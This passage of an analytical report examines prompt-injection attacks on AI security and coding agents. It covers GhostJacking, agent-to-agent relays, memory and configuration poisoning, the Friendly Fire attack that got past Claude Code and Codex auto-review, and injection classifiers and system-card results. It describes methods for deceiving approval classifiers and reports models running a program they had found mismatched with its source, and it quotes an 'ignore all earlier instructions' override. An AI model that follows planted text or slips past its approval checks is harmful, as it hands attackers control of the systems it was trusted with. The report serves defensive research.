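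Tenet has a commercial interest in that conclusion. *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company launched its product on 17 June, eight days after it published Agentjacking. The product simulates an agent's likely next moves and intervenes when they look dangerous. At DEF CON, Tenet's researchers said that "the real fix is behavioral runtime control at the agent", which is roughly what the company sells. Even if the demonstrations are sound, they could make the remedy look better than it is, and all the success rates come from Tenet.

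Tenet released a free tool, agent-jackstop, that blocks outbound network access for Cursor and Claude Code by default and requires a person to approve commands. Tenet says the network restriction alone stops the attacker's download and the data leak. The restriction would not stop the DNS attack, which downloads nothing and uses a Cloudflare connection that the operator set up on purpose.

Sternberg compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing, before vendors and customers had settled who was responsible for what. Sentry cannot see what a customer's agent does with an error report, and Anthropic doesn't know which package installations are normal at a given company. Only the customer can see both, and the customer also decides whether one agent can both read outsiders' text and change production systems. If an agent has both permissions, "every field an outsider can write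 to becomes a command line", according to an expert quoted in IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026).

### One agent's finding is another agent's evidence

Planted text can still do harm when one agent reads the logs and a separate agent makes the changes. The agents have to communicate, and the first can pass the text on to the second.

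Sentry has its own AI agent, Seer, which analyses errors. In Tenet's demonstration, Cursor queried Sentry's MCP server about an error. Seer read the injected report and returned the attacker's fix as part of its own analysis. Cursor accepted that analysis and ran the malicious package.

The relay removes the evidence of where the fix came from. The command first appears in an error message that anyone could have submitted, and a careful system could mark it as such. Seer then repeats the command in its own analysis, which comes from a vendor's diagnostic tool. A defence that tags attacker-controlled fields would not tag that analysis unless the software also recorded what Seer had read. Tenet gives no success rate for the relay, and the Sentry attack also works without it, so it's unknown how much Seer's endorsement adds.

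Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) measured something similar in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They attacked general-purpose systems in which one component, the orchestrator, assigns work to several agents. Text planted in web pages caused systems running on GPT-4o to execute the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. For some combinations of model and orchestrator, the rate was 100%. The attacks could succeed even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection and refused harmful actions.

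Testing agents one at a time can miss this problem. An agent that reads web pages may pass its test because it only reported what a page contained, and an agent that runs code may pass because it only obeyed the orchestrator. The range from 58% to 90% also came from systems with the same model, so how the agents are connected affects the risk. GPT-4o is old, and newer models may do better. The rates should not be applied directly to a SOC.

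An attacker can also exploit an agent's account without persuading the next agent. *I'll just call you*, a DEF CON 34 poster by Lisichkin from Pillar Security, describes such a path in adk-python, a public Google code repository. Several agents there sorted discussions, bug reports and proposed changes. An outsider could make them post comments containing text the outsider had chosen, which looked harmless at first.

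The same repository had other workflows, running on Google's Gemini, that could take actions. These started only if a comment met certain conditions, such as who had written it. The first agents posted with highly privileged access tokens, so their comments could meet conditions that an outsider's would not. An attacker could therefore start the Gemini agent by getting one of the first agents to mention it by name. The author check worked as designed, but an agent that passed it could be repeating an outsider's words. Lisichkin calls this a path towards "potential" supply-chain compromise and gives no success rate.

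Security products such as Microsoft's also divide the work between agents. If a triage agent accepted a forged approval from a log and passed it on as a finding, the next agent would have less reason to reject it than if that agent had read the log itself. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect in a deployed SOC product.

### Text that agents read again later

An ordinary prompt injection ends when the conversation does. The next investigation starts with a fresh context, so the planted text has no effect unless the agent retrieves it again. The injection can last much longer if the agent saves the text somewhere that later sessions read automatically.

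Many agents have a memory, a store of notes that the software adds to the model's context in later sessions. Suppose a triage agent reads a forged approval in a log entry and saves a note that a network address belongs to the company's own scanner. Months later, the agent could dismiss a real attack from that address because of the note. The attacker would not need to plant anything new, and the log entry might have expired by then.

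In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) poisoned the memories and knowledge bases of agents for driving, question answering and health records. With less than 0.1% of the records poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average and hardly affected ordinary requests. However, the attacker needed to write to the memory or knowledge base directly, and the attack took effect only when a request contained a chosen trigger phrase. In a SOC, an outsider could easily supply the trigger, since they can put any phrase in a log, but getting the agent to save the poisoned record would be harder.

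*A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker doesn't need direct access to an agent's memory store to plant malicious records in it. The attacker was an ordinary user of an agent whose users shared one memory, and planted the records by asking the agent a series of questions. The agent saved them more than 95% of the time, and the later attack succeeded about 70% of the time. The attacker could see each answer and adjust the next question, which gave them more control than an outsider who can only write to logs.

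Text can also persist in configuration files. Rehberger (2025), in *GitHub Copilot: Remote Code Execution via Prompt Injection*, planted text that made the coding assistant edit a project's settings file and turn off the requirement that a person approve its commands. The assistant could then run whatever the attacker wanted, and the requirement would have stayed off until somebody restored it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025. The demonstration covered one product and gave no success rate. Tenet says that GhostJacking can also leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools, and Infosecurity Magazine repeats the claim without figures.

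Runbooks, the written procedures that operations and security teams follow, may be easier to poison than either. An agent that appears to have resolved an incident could write up the steps for next time. If the fix came from an attacker, the write-up would turn it into company procedure, which both people and agents might follow. There is no measured case of this. The nearest evidence is Llama 3.3's tendency to issue dangerous commands after reading Shah's harmless records, some of which described completed repairs.

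None of these persistence experiments involved a deployed security agent, so it is unknown how often a planted log entry would end up in such an agent's memory or runbooks. The cleanup work is easier to predict. Deleting the attacker's log entry would leave the agent's notes in place, and responders would have to check everything it had written since it first read the entry. The hijacked DNS records in Tenet's main demonstration would also remain until somebody corrected them, and the agent had already reported the issue as resolved.

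## Code reviewers that run the code they inspect

In Tenet's Datadog and Sentry attacks, the agent had to download the attacker's program. An agent that reviews an outside software library already has the library's files on its machine and often has good reason to run some of them, because running a program can expose faults that are hard to see in its code. OpenAI found that its code reviewer caught more problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run code. But if the library is hostile, such a reviewer might run the attacker's code before anyone has decided whether to trust it.

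### A security checker that launches malware

On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, published an attack of this kind called Friendly Fire. They added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library that looks up map coordinates, and asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to test the folder's security. Both agents ran the planted program on the machine that hosted them, which gave the attacker remote code execution.

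The researchers edited the README to give the agents a reason to run the program. The new lines recommend a security-checking script to anyone about to propose a change. They read like ordinary advice to contributors and don't address an AI model or give it orders. The script mentions three genuine tools for checking Python code, but it also launches a compiled program that carries the attack.

The researchers expected Claude Code to distrust the malicious program, because they had often seen it examine the machine code of unfamiliar programs before running them. So they added a decoy, the source code of a harmless checking tool with a matching name, and copied pieces of its text into the malicious program. An agent that compared the two found the same text in both and concluded that the program had been compiled from the harmless source. Matching text is poor evidence for that conclusion,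 since anyone can copy text into a program. A safer agent would have compiled the source itself and run only the result.

No part of geopy calls the program, which makes it less likely to set off conventional security tools.

Like the false remedies in the AIOpsDoom trials, the attack fits the agent's task. The user wanted a security test and the project's documentation supplied one, so running the security checker looked like what the user had asked for. Claude Code had stopped a much cruder attempt in May, when the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, planted an instruction telling coding agents to delete their jqwik tests and code. Deleting code conflicts with almost any task a user might set.

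The wording of the request probably helped the attack too. Security testing often involves running software, so an agent could reasonably take the request as permission to do so. A request to read the code without executing anything might have produced a different result, since Nakajima's forensic agent was very sensitive to such differences in wording. Milanov and Khlaaf report the attack with only one wording.

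When asked directly whether they saw any prompt injection in geopy's source code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both said no. A human reader might have given the same answer, because the planted lines contained no instruction to an AI model. The agents' more serious mistake was to judge the program safe.

### A classifier in place of a person

Coding agents can ask the user to approve each risky command, but this interrupts long jobs, and people tend to approve almost everything. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore offer modes in which a second model approves commands instead. Anthropic launched its version as a research preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Friendly Fire worked against this mode and Codex's equivalent, auto-review.

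Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without review, but most shell commands go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. The classifier makes a quick decision on each command and reasons at length only about those it initially flags. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the files the agent has read and the agent's explanations so that neither an attacker's text nor those explanations can influence the classifier. A separate probe scans the files and web pages the agent reads and adds a warning if something looks like an injection.

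Anthropic's example is a planted instruction to send the contents of a password file to a web address. The classifier can block that command without seeing the instruction, because sending secrets to a stranger is dangerous whatever the reason. In Friendly Fire, the command looks harmless. The user has asked for a security test of a folder, and the agent's command runs a security script in that folder. The danger is in the contents of the script and the program, which the classifier cannot see. This is a likely reason the classifier allowed the command, though Milanov and Khlaaf don't establish the cause.

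Anthropic's default rules were also ambiguous. They blocked code copied from outside repositories (online project folders) but treated the repository in which the user was working as trusted. A library that a developer downloads and then opens in Claude Code fits both descriptions.

Codex relies more on its sandbox. By default, the sandbox has no network access and allows changes only within the project's folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewing model judges only requests to go beyond these limits, so commands that can run inside the sandbox start without review.

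| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the second model reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What it sees | The user's messages and the agent's commands | The user's messages, the agent's updates, and relevant commands and their results |
| Risky actions it missed in the company's tests | 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 9.7% of synthetic cases of the same general kind |
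| What happens after repeated refusals | A person takes over after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Codex stops after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

The two companies used different test cases, so the miss rates don't show which system is better. Anthropic's figure is also imprecise, since 17% of 52 is only about nine cases.

OpenAI's reviewer can see text that the agent has read, including an attacker's, so it may notice a deception or be deceived itself. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running code remotely, stealing secrets or uploading data. In the paper's illustration of use inside OpenAI, however, only 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer, because the rest stayed within the sandbox.

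The 99.3% figure is therefore compatible with Friendly Fire's success. Milanov and Khlaaf don't say whether Codex's reviewer approved the malicious program or the program ran inside the sandbox, where it needed no approval. The Hacker News describes the tested setup as having no sandbox. That is plausible for Claude Code, whose sandbox is optional, but doesn't match Codex's documented defaults. If the program stayed in Codex's sandbox, the attacker gained much less than full access to the host.

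### Models that saw the mismatch

The researchers wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked without changes on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the program and the decoy source did not belong to the official version of geopy, but ran the program anyway. Opus 4.8 also ran the program in some runs after finding that it didn't match the source.

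In Shah's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly removed a suspicious address from a planted command and ran the rest. The Opus runs are more troubling because the disguise had failed. The decoy existed only to make the program look trustworthy, and a mismatch between a program and its supposed source is a classic sign of tampering. A human reviewer who found such a mismatch would be expected to stop and report it.

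A fixed rule against running programs from the folder under review would not depend on the model's judgment. Daniel Vaughan's *The Friendly Fire Exploit* (2026), an independent blog post about Codex, includes a sample rule that looks for script file extensions. It could stop the security script but would miss the compiled program, which has no such extension and which the models sometimes ran directly. A rule broad enough to stop both would also prevent the agent from running the project's own tests, which is part of why it is useful as a reviewer.

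In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI argued from these runs that a more capable and compliant agent can be better at carrying out whatever instruction reaches it. The experiment doesn't test this. Showing it would require measuring how often each model ran the program, and the researchers published no such rates.

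### What the demonstration leaves open

Milanov and Khlaaf repeated the attack on these models "numerous times, with success". They don't give the number of attempts or failures, so the success rate could be 30% or nearly 100%. Even a 30% rate would be serious if the attack were in a popular library that thousands of developers might review, but the difference would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to use one of these agents. The public version of the attack replaces the malicious program with a harmless one, so other researchers could measure the rate.

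The experiment also ended as soon as the program ran. The researchers did not try to gain higher privileges, move to other machines, or combine the attack with a sandbox escape. The Hacker News knew of no criminal use when it reported the attack in July.

To use Friendly Fire in a real attack, an attacker would need control of a library's files, either as its maintainer or by breaking into the project. Attackers gained this control over the PyTorch Lightning library in April 2026. But someone with this control could also put malicious code in the library itself, where it would run on its users' machines. If a developer was going to install the library anyway, having an agent review it first might leave them no worse off.

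Friendly Fire adds the most danger when the review determines whether anyone installs the library. Suppose a company has an agent inspect every update to the outside software it uses. A malicious update could run its program during the inspection meant to keep it out. If the machine running the inspection holds passwords or signing keys, the attacker might gain more from the review than from an ordinary installation.

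### Changes since July

The researchers told both companies about the attack, although it fell outside the companies' disclosure policies. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports that neither company had answered its request for comment by publication, and neither seems to have replied publicly since. No one seems to have published a test of Friendly Fire against the versions the companies have released since.

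In July, the attack on Claude Code worked only if the user had turned on auto mode. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By late November, according to Anthropic, it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Scripted runs, which a company might use to check updates automatically, start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. A developer who now opens Claude Code and asks it to review a library will usually meet the attack's main requirement without changing a setting.

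Anthropic justified the change with an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. This is good evidence for using the classifier when a command looks dangerous. In Friendly Fire, the command looks like a routine security check, so the 89% may not apply. A person who saw only the script's name might well have approved it too.

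Before the change, Anthropic also strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and its surroundings. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The share of these attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 or two newer Claude models in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review. Trajectory Labs gave the agents tools for controlling a web browser, and the attacks aimed at harms such as data theft and fraud, not at a code review. The classifier also had few attacks left to block, because only 0.09% succeeded when Claude ran without it. Sonnet 5 had run AI Now's program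 in the same mode weeks earlier, so its perfect score on these attacks reveals little about how it handles others.

Opus 5 was one of the models with a perfect score in the commissioned Trajectory Labs test. Outside that test, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports code execution in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts, starting from a request to summarise a website.

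OpenAI also changed auto-review, though it did not link the changes to Friendly Fire. On 9 July it released a stricter prompt for the reviewer. Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports that the new prompt made the reviewer treat ordinary uploads to private repositories as data theft, and that OpenAI withdrew the prompt. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes another update, on 5 August, which introduced safer review defaults for models with strong hacking skills. A stricter reviewer would help only with actions it reviews, and it does not review programs that run inside Codex's sandbox.

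### Whether to use these agents at all

Milanov and Khlaaf conclude that the problem goes far beyond one attack. In a policy brief, the AI Now Institute advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code, can reach security-critical systems, or produces output that informs security decisions. The institute does not accept human approval as a sufficient safeguard, because people stop paying attention when they must approve many commands.

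Friendly Fire supports the warning about agents that can run code. The warning about output is much broader and would rule out nearly every agent in a SOC, including one that only reads alerts and suggests a label. Friendly Fire did not test such agents. Pandey and Bhujang's experiments and Nakajima's are better evidence for the warning about output, since they show planted text changing a model's conclusions. Whether that justifies giving up these agents depends on what would replace them. If most alerts would otherwise go unread, an agent that an attacker can sometimes deceive might still be an improvement.

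AI Now also argues that model makers can't fix the flaw by changing the model, because models can't reliably distinguish instructions from data. Mahammadli agrees that training can't remove the weakness.

The attack's success on four models from two companies shows that the weakness was widespread in mid-2026, but not that it is permanent. In the runs where a model noticed the mismatch, it already had reason to be suspicious. A model trained to stop at that point would resist those versions of the attack, even if it still couldn't separate instructions from data perfectly. The attacker could then improve the disguise in ways the researchers describe but have not yet tried. Training might therefore make the attack much harder without ever guaranteeing safety, and neither company claims such a guarantee. In their documentation, OpenAI warns that auto-review can make mistakes "especially in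 adversarial or unusual contexts", and Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

Mahammadli accepts that the flaw exists but rejects AI Now's conclusion about defensive work. Mahammadli sees the danger in letting one process read untrusted text, run commands and reach sensitive systems, with only a classifier to stop it. A company could keep the reviewer and separate those powers. AI Now anticipates this objection, arguing that restricting an agent often removes the automation that made it attractive, and that sandboxes also have flaws. Losing automation is a real drawback for a reviewer that needs to run tests, but a much smaller one for a reviewer that only has to read a proposed change and raise an alarm.

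### The case for deployment

The US government and the large AI companies have been acting contrary to AI Now's advice. The institute criticises initiatives such as the executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, for speeding up the use of defensive AI. Supporters argue that attackers will use AI to find flaws in software, so defenders need to find and repair them first. Sawers (2026) reports in *Anthropic details how attackers are weaponising Claude Code* that Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually.

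Anthropic announced its main programme, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. The company brought in more than 40 organisations to do defensive work with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. According to Konrad (2026), Anthropic said the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI followed in June with Daybreak, whose Patch the Planet initiative helps open-source maintainers analyse, repair and test their code. ITPro later reported OpenAI's announcement that a newer model had found thousands of flaws in the Linux kernel.

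Smaller programmes report benefits in everyday work. OpenAI uses an AI reviewer to check every proposed change to its code, and credits it with catching problems serious enough to block a launch. The design-software company Figma also uses AI to review every change. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, reports that Figma raised the share of warnings that were correct from 15% to 80% after staff labelled eight weeks of false alarms. At 15%, engineers would have had to dismiss more than five false warnings for every real problem, and would probably have stopped reading the warnings.

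These results show that AI reviewers can find real flaws, and AI Now's experiment doesn't contradict this. But the results don't measure how often a hostile project could take over a reviewer, because they count the flaws reviewers found, not the attacks on reviewers. The risk from a planted program is lower when a company scans its employees' code than when it scans a stranger's library, although most company software includes outside libraries too.

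As part of AI Now's case, Milanov and Khlaaf argue that defenders have little reason to accept new risks because AI's advantages for attackers are "yet-to-be-substantiated". Doubt about those advantages was already hard to sustain by July 2026, because an attacker that identified itself as an AI agent had broken into an automated process at Datadog in February.

### An AI reviewer at Datadog

Datadog, the monitoring company whose logs Tenet later used in its attack, publishes much of its software as open source and receives nearly 10,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) each week from employees and outsiders. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes BewAIre, the system Datadog uses to check them. BewAIre extracts the changed lines, adds context and has language models classify the change as benign or malicious in two stages. If the change is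 classified as malicious, BewAIre alerts Datadog's security team.

In late February and early March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, attacked nine repositories belonging to six organisations. It submitted a pull request to a Datadog repository with a shell command hidden in a file name. BewAIre raised an alert 33 seconds later, and also flagged a second malicious request that arrived 18 minutes after the first.

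The alerts were correct, but they did not stop the attack. Datadog had an automated workflow that copied the names of changed files into a script, and the script ran the command in the file name. It first ran the command 17 seconds after the first request arrived, before BewAIre had raised its alert. The command failed that time but succeeded on the second attempt, and two minutes later the attacker had added a harmless commit (a saved change) to the repository on a new branch. Datadog merged a fix for the workflow that afternoon.

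Ordinary access controls kept the damage small. Datadog's rules prevented the workflow from changing the main version of the software or approving a pull request, and the workflow had no access to critical secrets. BewAIre alerted the team almost immediately, so they could investigate while the attack was still going on. If the alert had automatically suspended the workflow, it might have prevented the second, successful attempt.

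The case is weaker evidence of whether BewAIre can resist manipulation. The malicious requests targeted the workflow, and Datadog describes no text in them meant to deceive an AI reviewer. An attacker who knew about BewAIre might have added a convincing explanation for the odd file name. Hamsen and colleagues also give no overall rate of missed attacks or false alarms, so two correct alerts cannot show how reliable the system is.

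The same attacker did try to manipulate another AI system at Datadog, a Claude model that assigns new bug reports to the right team. In two reports, the attacker told Claude to ignore all earlier instructions. One report also included an order to label every open report, and the other an order to add the attacker to a list of code owners. Claude recognised both as attacks and continued its normal work. These were direct overrides, the kind that never changed a label in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, so the result is encouraging but gives little evidence of how Claude would handle a disguised attack such as Friendly Fire.

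AI Now's advice would rule out BewAIre, which reads strangers' code and returns verdicts that inform security decisions. But in the design Datadog describes, the model only reads and classifies changes, without running the code. An attacker who deceived it would prevent an alert but would not gain control of a machine, and the restrictions on the repository would still apply. The deception could do more harm if Datadog's engineers start reviewing changes less carefully when the model classifies them as benign.

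## Whether better models and injection filters stop the attacks

The Claude model that ignored two hostile bug reports at Datadog probably owed much of its resistance to training, which model makers have since improved. A company can also put a classifier in front of a model to catch planted text. With either defence, the vendor supplies the better model or the filter and the rest of the system doesn't change, so the agent still reads the same logs with the same tools.

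### Training a model to rank its sources

A chat model receives each piece of text with a marker for its source, such as the application's developer, the user or a tool. Model makers train the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and to treat text that a tool returns as having no authority of its own. The training uses many conversations in which a lower-ranking source contradicts a higher one, and it rewards the model for continuing with the legitimate task.

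People can't write enough of these conversations by hand, so OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, rewarding it for the attacks it found. OpenAI then trains its main models to resist such attacks. This training must also preserve the model's ability to do legitimate work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), since a model could resist every injection by ignoring everything it reads.

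A ranking of sources determines which instruction a model should follow when instructions conflict. A forged approval or diagnosis contains no instruction, so the ranking doesn't apply. This may be why forged data worked much better than planted instructions in Choi and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.2.

The ranking also depends on the application labelling each text correctly. When an analyst pastes a suspicious log entry into a chat, the attacker's sentence becomes part of the user's message and seems to have the user's authority. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, lists pasted text in user messages among the changes from Opus 5, so two models from the same company can handle it differently. Labels can also get lost between agents, as when Sentry's agent repeated an attacker's fix as its own analysis.

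### Classifiers in front of the model

An injection classifier is a second model, usually a much smaller one, that reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to contain an attack. The operator sets a threshold, and the software either blocks text that scores above it or passes that text on with a warning. A classifier can recognise new wording if it resembles the training examples, unlike a filter that searches for known phrases.

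Nearly all the planted texts in LogJack and the AIOpsDoom trials got past commercial filters. The filters did catch Shah's payloads outside the log format, so an application could try sending each field's value to the classifier separately, without the timestamps and service names. This would require many more checks, and Shah did not test it, but log parsers already split entries into fields.

Even a good classifier would produce many false warnings at the volume of data a SOC handles. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 log entries a day and ten of them contain planted text. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce nine correct warnings and about 1,000 false ones. With a higher threshold, it will produce fewer false warnings but usually miss more attacks. Security logs are also unusually hard to classify because they are full of hostile text, such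 as database attacks, that isn't aimed at a model.

The software also has to do something with the text it flags. If it drops flagged log entries, an attacker can hide an entry by adding an obvious injection to it, without having to deceive the model.

Model makers now combine better models with injection filters. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats model training and safeguards that run while the model is in use as separate protections. According to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Boris Cherny of Anthropic has said that a well-trained model, injection probes and Claude Code's auto mode together reduce the attacks' success rate to about zero.

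A second layer of defense adds less protection when it fails on the same texts as the first. If a model obeys 2% of planted texts, a classifier misses 10%, and the failures are unrelated, 0.2% of the texts would get past both. But texts that look like routine maintenance notes could get past both, and if most of the texts the model obeys were like that, the combined rate would stay close to 2%. VentureBeat reported that in one test of Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a graphical interface, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

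### The system cards of late 2026

The newest models do much better than that. Companies publish the results of their injection tests in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, supplies many of the attacks. It runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents through planted text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large one whose organisers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes.

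The table's OpenAI figures come from the Astra system card, and its Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The success rate for 15 attempts is the chance that at least one works.

| Model | Source of the attacks | Attempts | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 curated attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 curated attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
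| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 1 | 0.21% |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios for browser agents. The Claude and GPT figures may come from different selections of Gray Swan's attacks, so they are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. Comparing models from the same company is safer, and each company's newer model improved on its predecessor by a factor of about three.

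Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model simply as more resistant, but the system card also warns that, in at least some circumstances, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

Gray Swan's curated attacks came from contests that ended months before OpenAI released Astra, so their writers had revised them only against older models. The 8.5% is therefore the success rate of an attacker who has 15 good attack texts but no chance to learn from Astra's replies.

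GPT-Red can write new attacks, but OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. Astra had therefore practised on similar attacks, and the result may overstate its resistance. Against GPT-Red, Astra's failure rate was 18 times lower than its predecessor's, but against Gray Swan's attacks it was only about three times lower. The two tests count success differently, but that explains little of the gap. More likely, some of what Astra learned was specific to the attacker it trained against. OpenAI tested jailbreaks with attackers it had kept out of training, which is a better design, but it describes no such separation for GPT-Red's injection tests.

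Another OpenAI test suggests that the improvement does carry over to new situations. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board filled with improper instructions, such as to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra never followed them, although it still interacted with the board in 27% of runs.

### Harmful actions and false verdicts

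Gray Swan's tests for OpenAI count an attack as successful if it leads the agent to take a harmful action, such as stealing or destroying data, compromising a system or making an unauthorised payment. A model that called an intrusion harmless after reading a forged approval, or left the intrusion out of a summary, would have done none of these things.

The system cards therefore provide evidence about attacks that try to make an agent act, but little about attacks that try to hide something or mislead an analyst. Training may also protect models better against the first group than the second. A model can learn to resist any text that leads towards sending out a password, because that action is visibly harmful. But labelling an alert "benign" is not suspicious in itself, since a triage agent correctly gives most alerts that label.

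The best measurements of false verdicts, such as Pandey and Bhujang's on gpt-4o-mini and Nakajima's on four models from 2025, come from older or smaller models. Astra and Opus 5.5 would very likely do better, but how much better is unknown. Forged data succeeded against GPT-5.2, so resistance to planted instructions may not protect against it. A vendor could easily test this by running Pandey and Bhujang's forged approvals through a current model.

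### Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four tests

Results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 vary widely between tests. In Shah's 160 LogJack trials, it never ran a planted command word for word. SC Media reported that Tenet's GhostJacking attack succeeded against it about 90% of the time. In Friendly Fire, AI Now's researchers repeatedly got it to run their program, but they published no success rate. In a Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios, a single attempt succeeded about 14% of the time, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's published results.

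Chance can't explain the difference between the LogJack and GhostJacking results. Shah calculates that zero successes in 160 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, while even a cautious estimate based on Tenet's nine in ten success rate is above 50%.

The rates differ partly because Shah and Tenet measured success differently. For the headline figure, Shah counted only exact copies of the attacker's command, whereas Tenet presumably counted any run in which the agent made the change the attacker wanted. If every other dangerous command that Sonnet 4.6 issued in LogJack also counted as a success, its rate would rise to 19%, still far below 90%.

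The tools also differed, because Tenet's agent had a connection made for changing Cloudflare settings. But Tenet's Datadog attack also worked on Sonnet 4.6, and it required the agent to download and run a package from npm. Shah's six dangerous payloads included an npm attack too, and Sonnet 4.6 ran none of the six in 30 trials. This makes the tools a weaker explanation for the difference in results, though Tenet gave no success rate for the Datadog attack, which may work less often than the Cloudflare one.

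Shah's instructions to the agent were not especially cautious either. In further trials, Shah told the models to execute a fix directly as soon as they identified one. GPT-4o then ran the remote-code payloads in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22, but neither Claude model ran any.

The remaining possible explanation is the planted text. Shah used the same payloads for every model, whereas Milanov and Khlaaf wrote Friendly Fire specifically for Sonnet 4.6, and Tenet may have revised its Cloudflare text in response to the model's refusals. Most likely, Sonnet 4.6 resists text written for models in general but is much more vulnerable to text tailored to both it and a particular product.

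This is an inference. To confirm it, a researcher would have to test both Shah's texts and revised ones on the same agent, with the same tools, and count successes the same way. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes a roughly similar method, drawn from a study of 14 models. It uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time.

Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to attack varies just as much. It resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, though the same kind of attack often succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Willison (2026) reported another trial in which people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. The assistant's instructions listed things it must never do because of an email, such as running commands or disclosing credentials.

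Such a list suits an assistant whose secrets have nothing to do with its incoming mail. It would suit a triage agent less well, because that agent is supposed to change its verdict based on what strangers write. Still, 6,000 failed attempts are hard to dismiss, and Willison takes them as a sign that training has made these attacks much harder. A company choosing a security agent should look for results from tests of that agent, with its own tools and instructions, rather than rely on a figure for the underlying model.

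### Attackers who revise their text

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Researchers often test the defences they propose only against a fixed set of older attacks, which makes the defences look stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used automated searches and human testers to attack 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Shah cites an earlier paper in which Zhan and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past all eight defences they tested.

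These results apply to both classifiers and models trained to resist injection. An attacker with a copy of a classifier can reword a text until its score falls below the threshold. Attacking a trained model takes more effort, but an attacker can learn from each refusal which part of the text looked suspicious.

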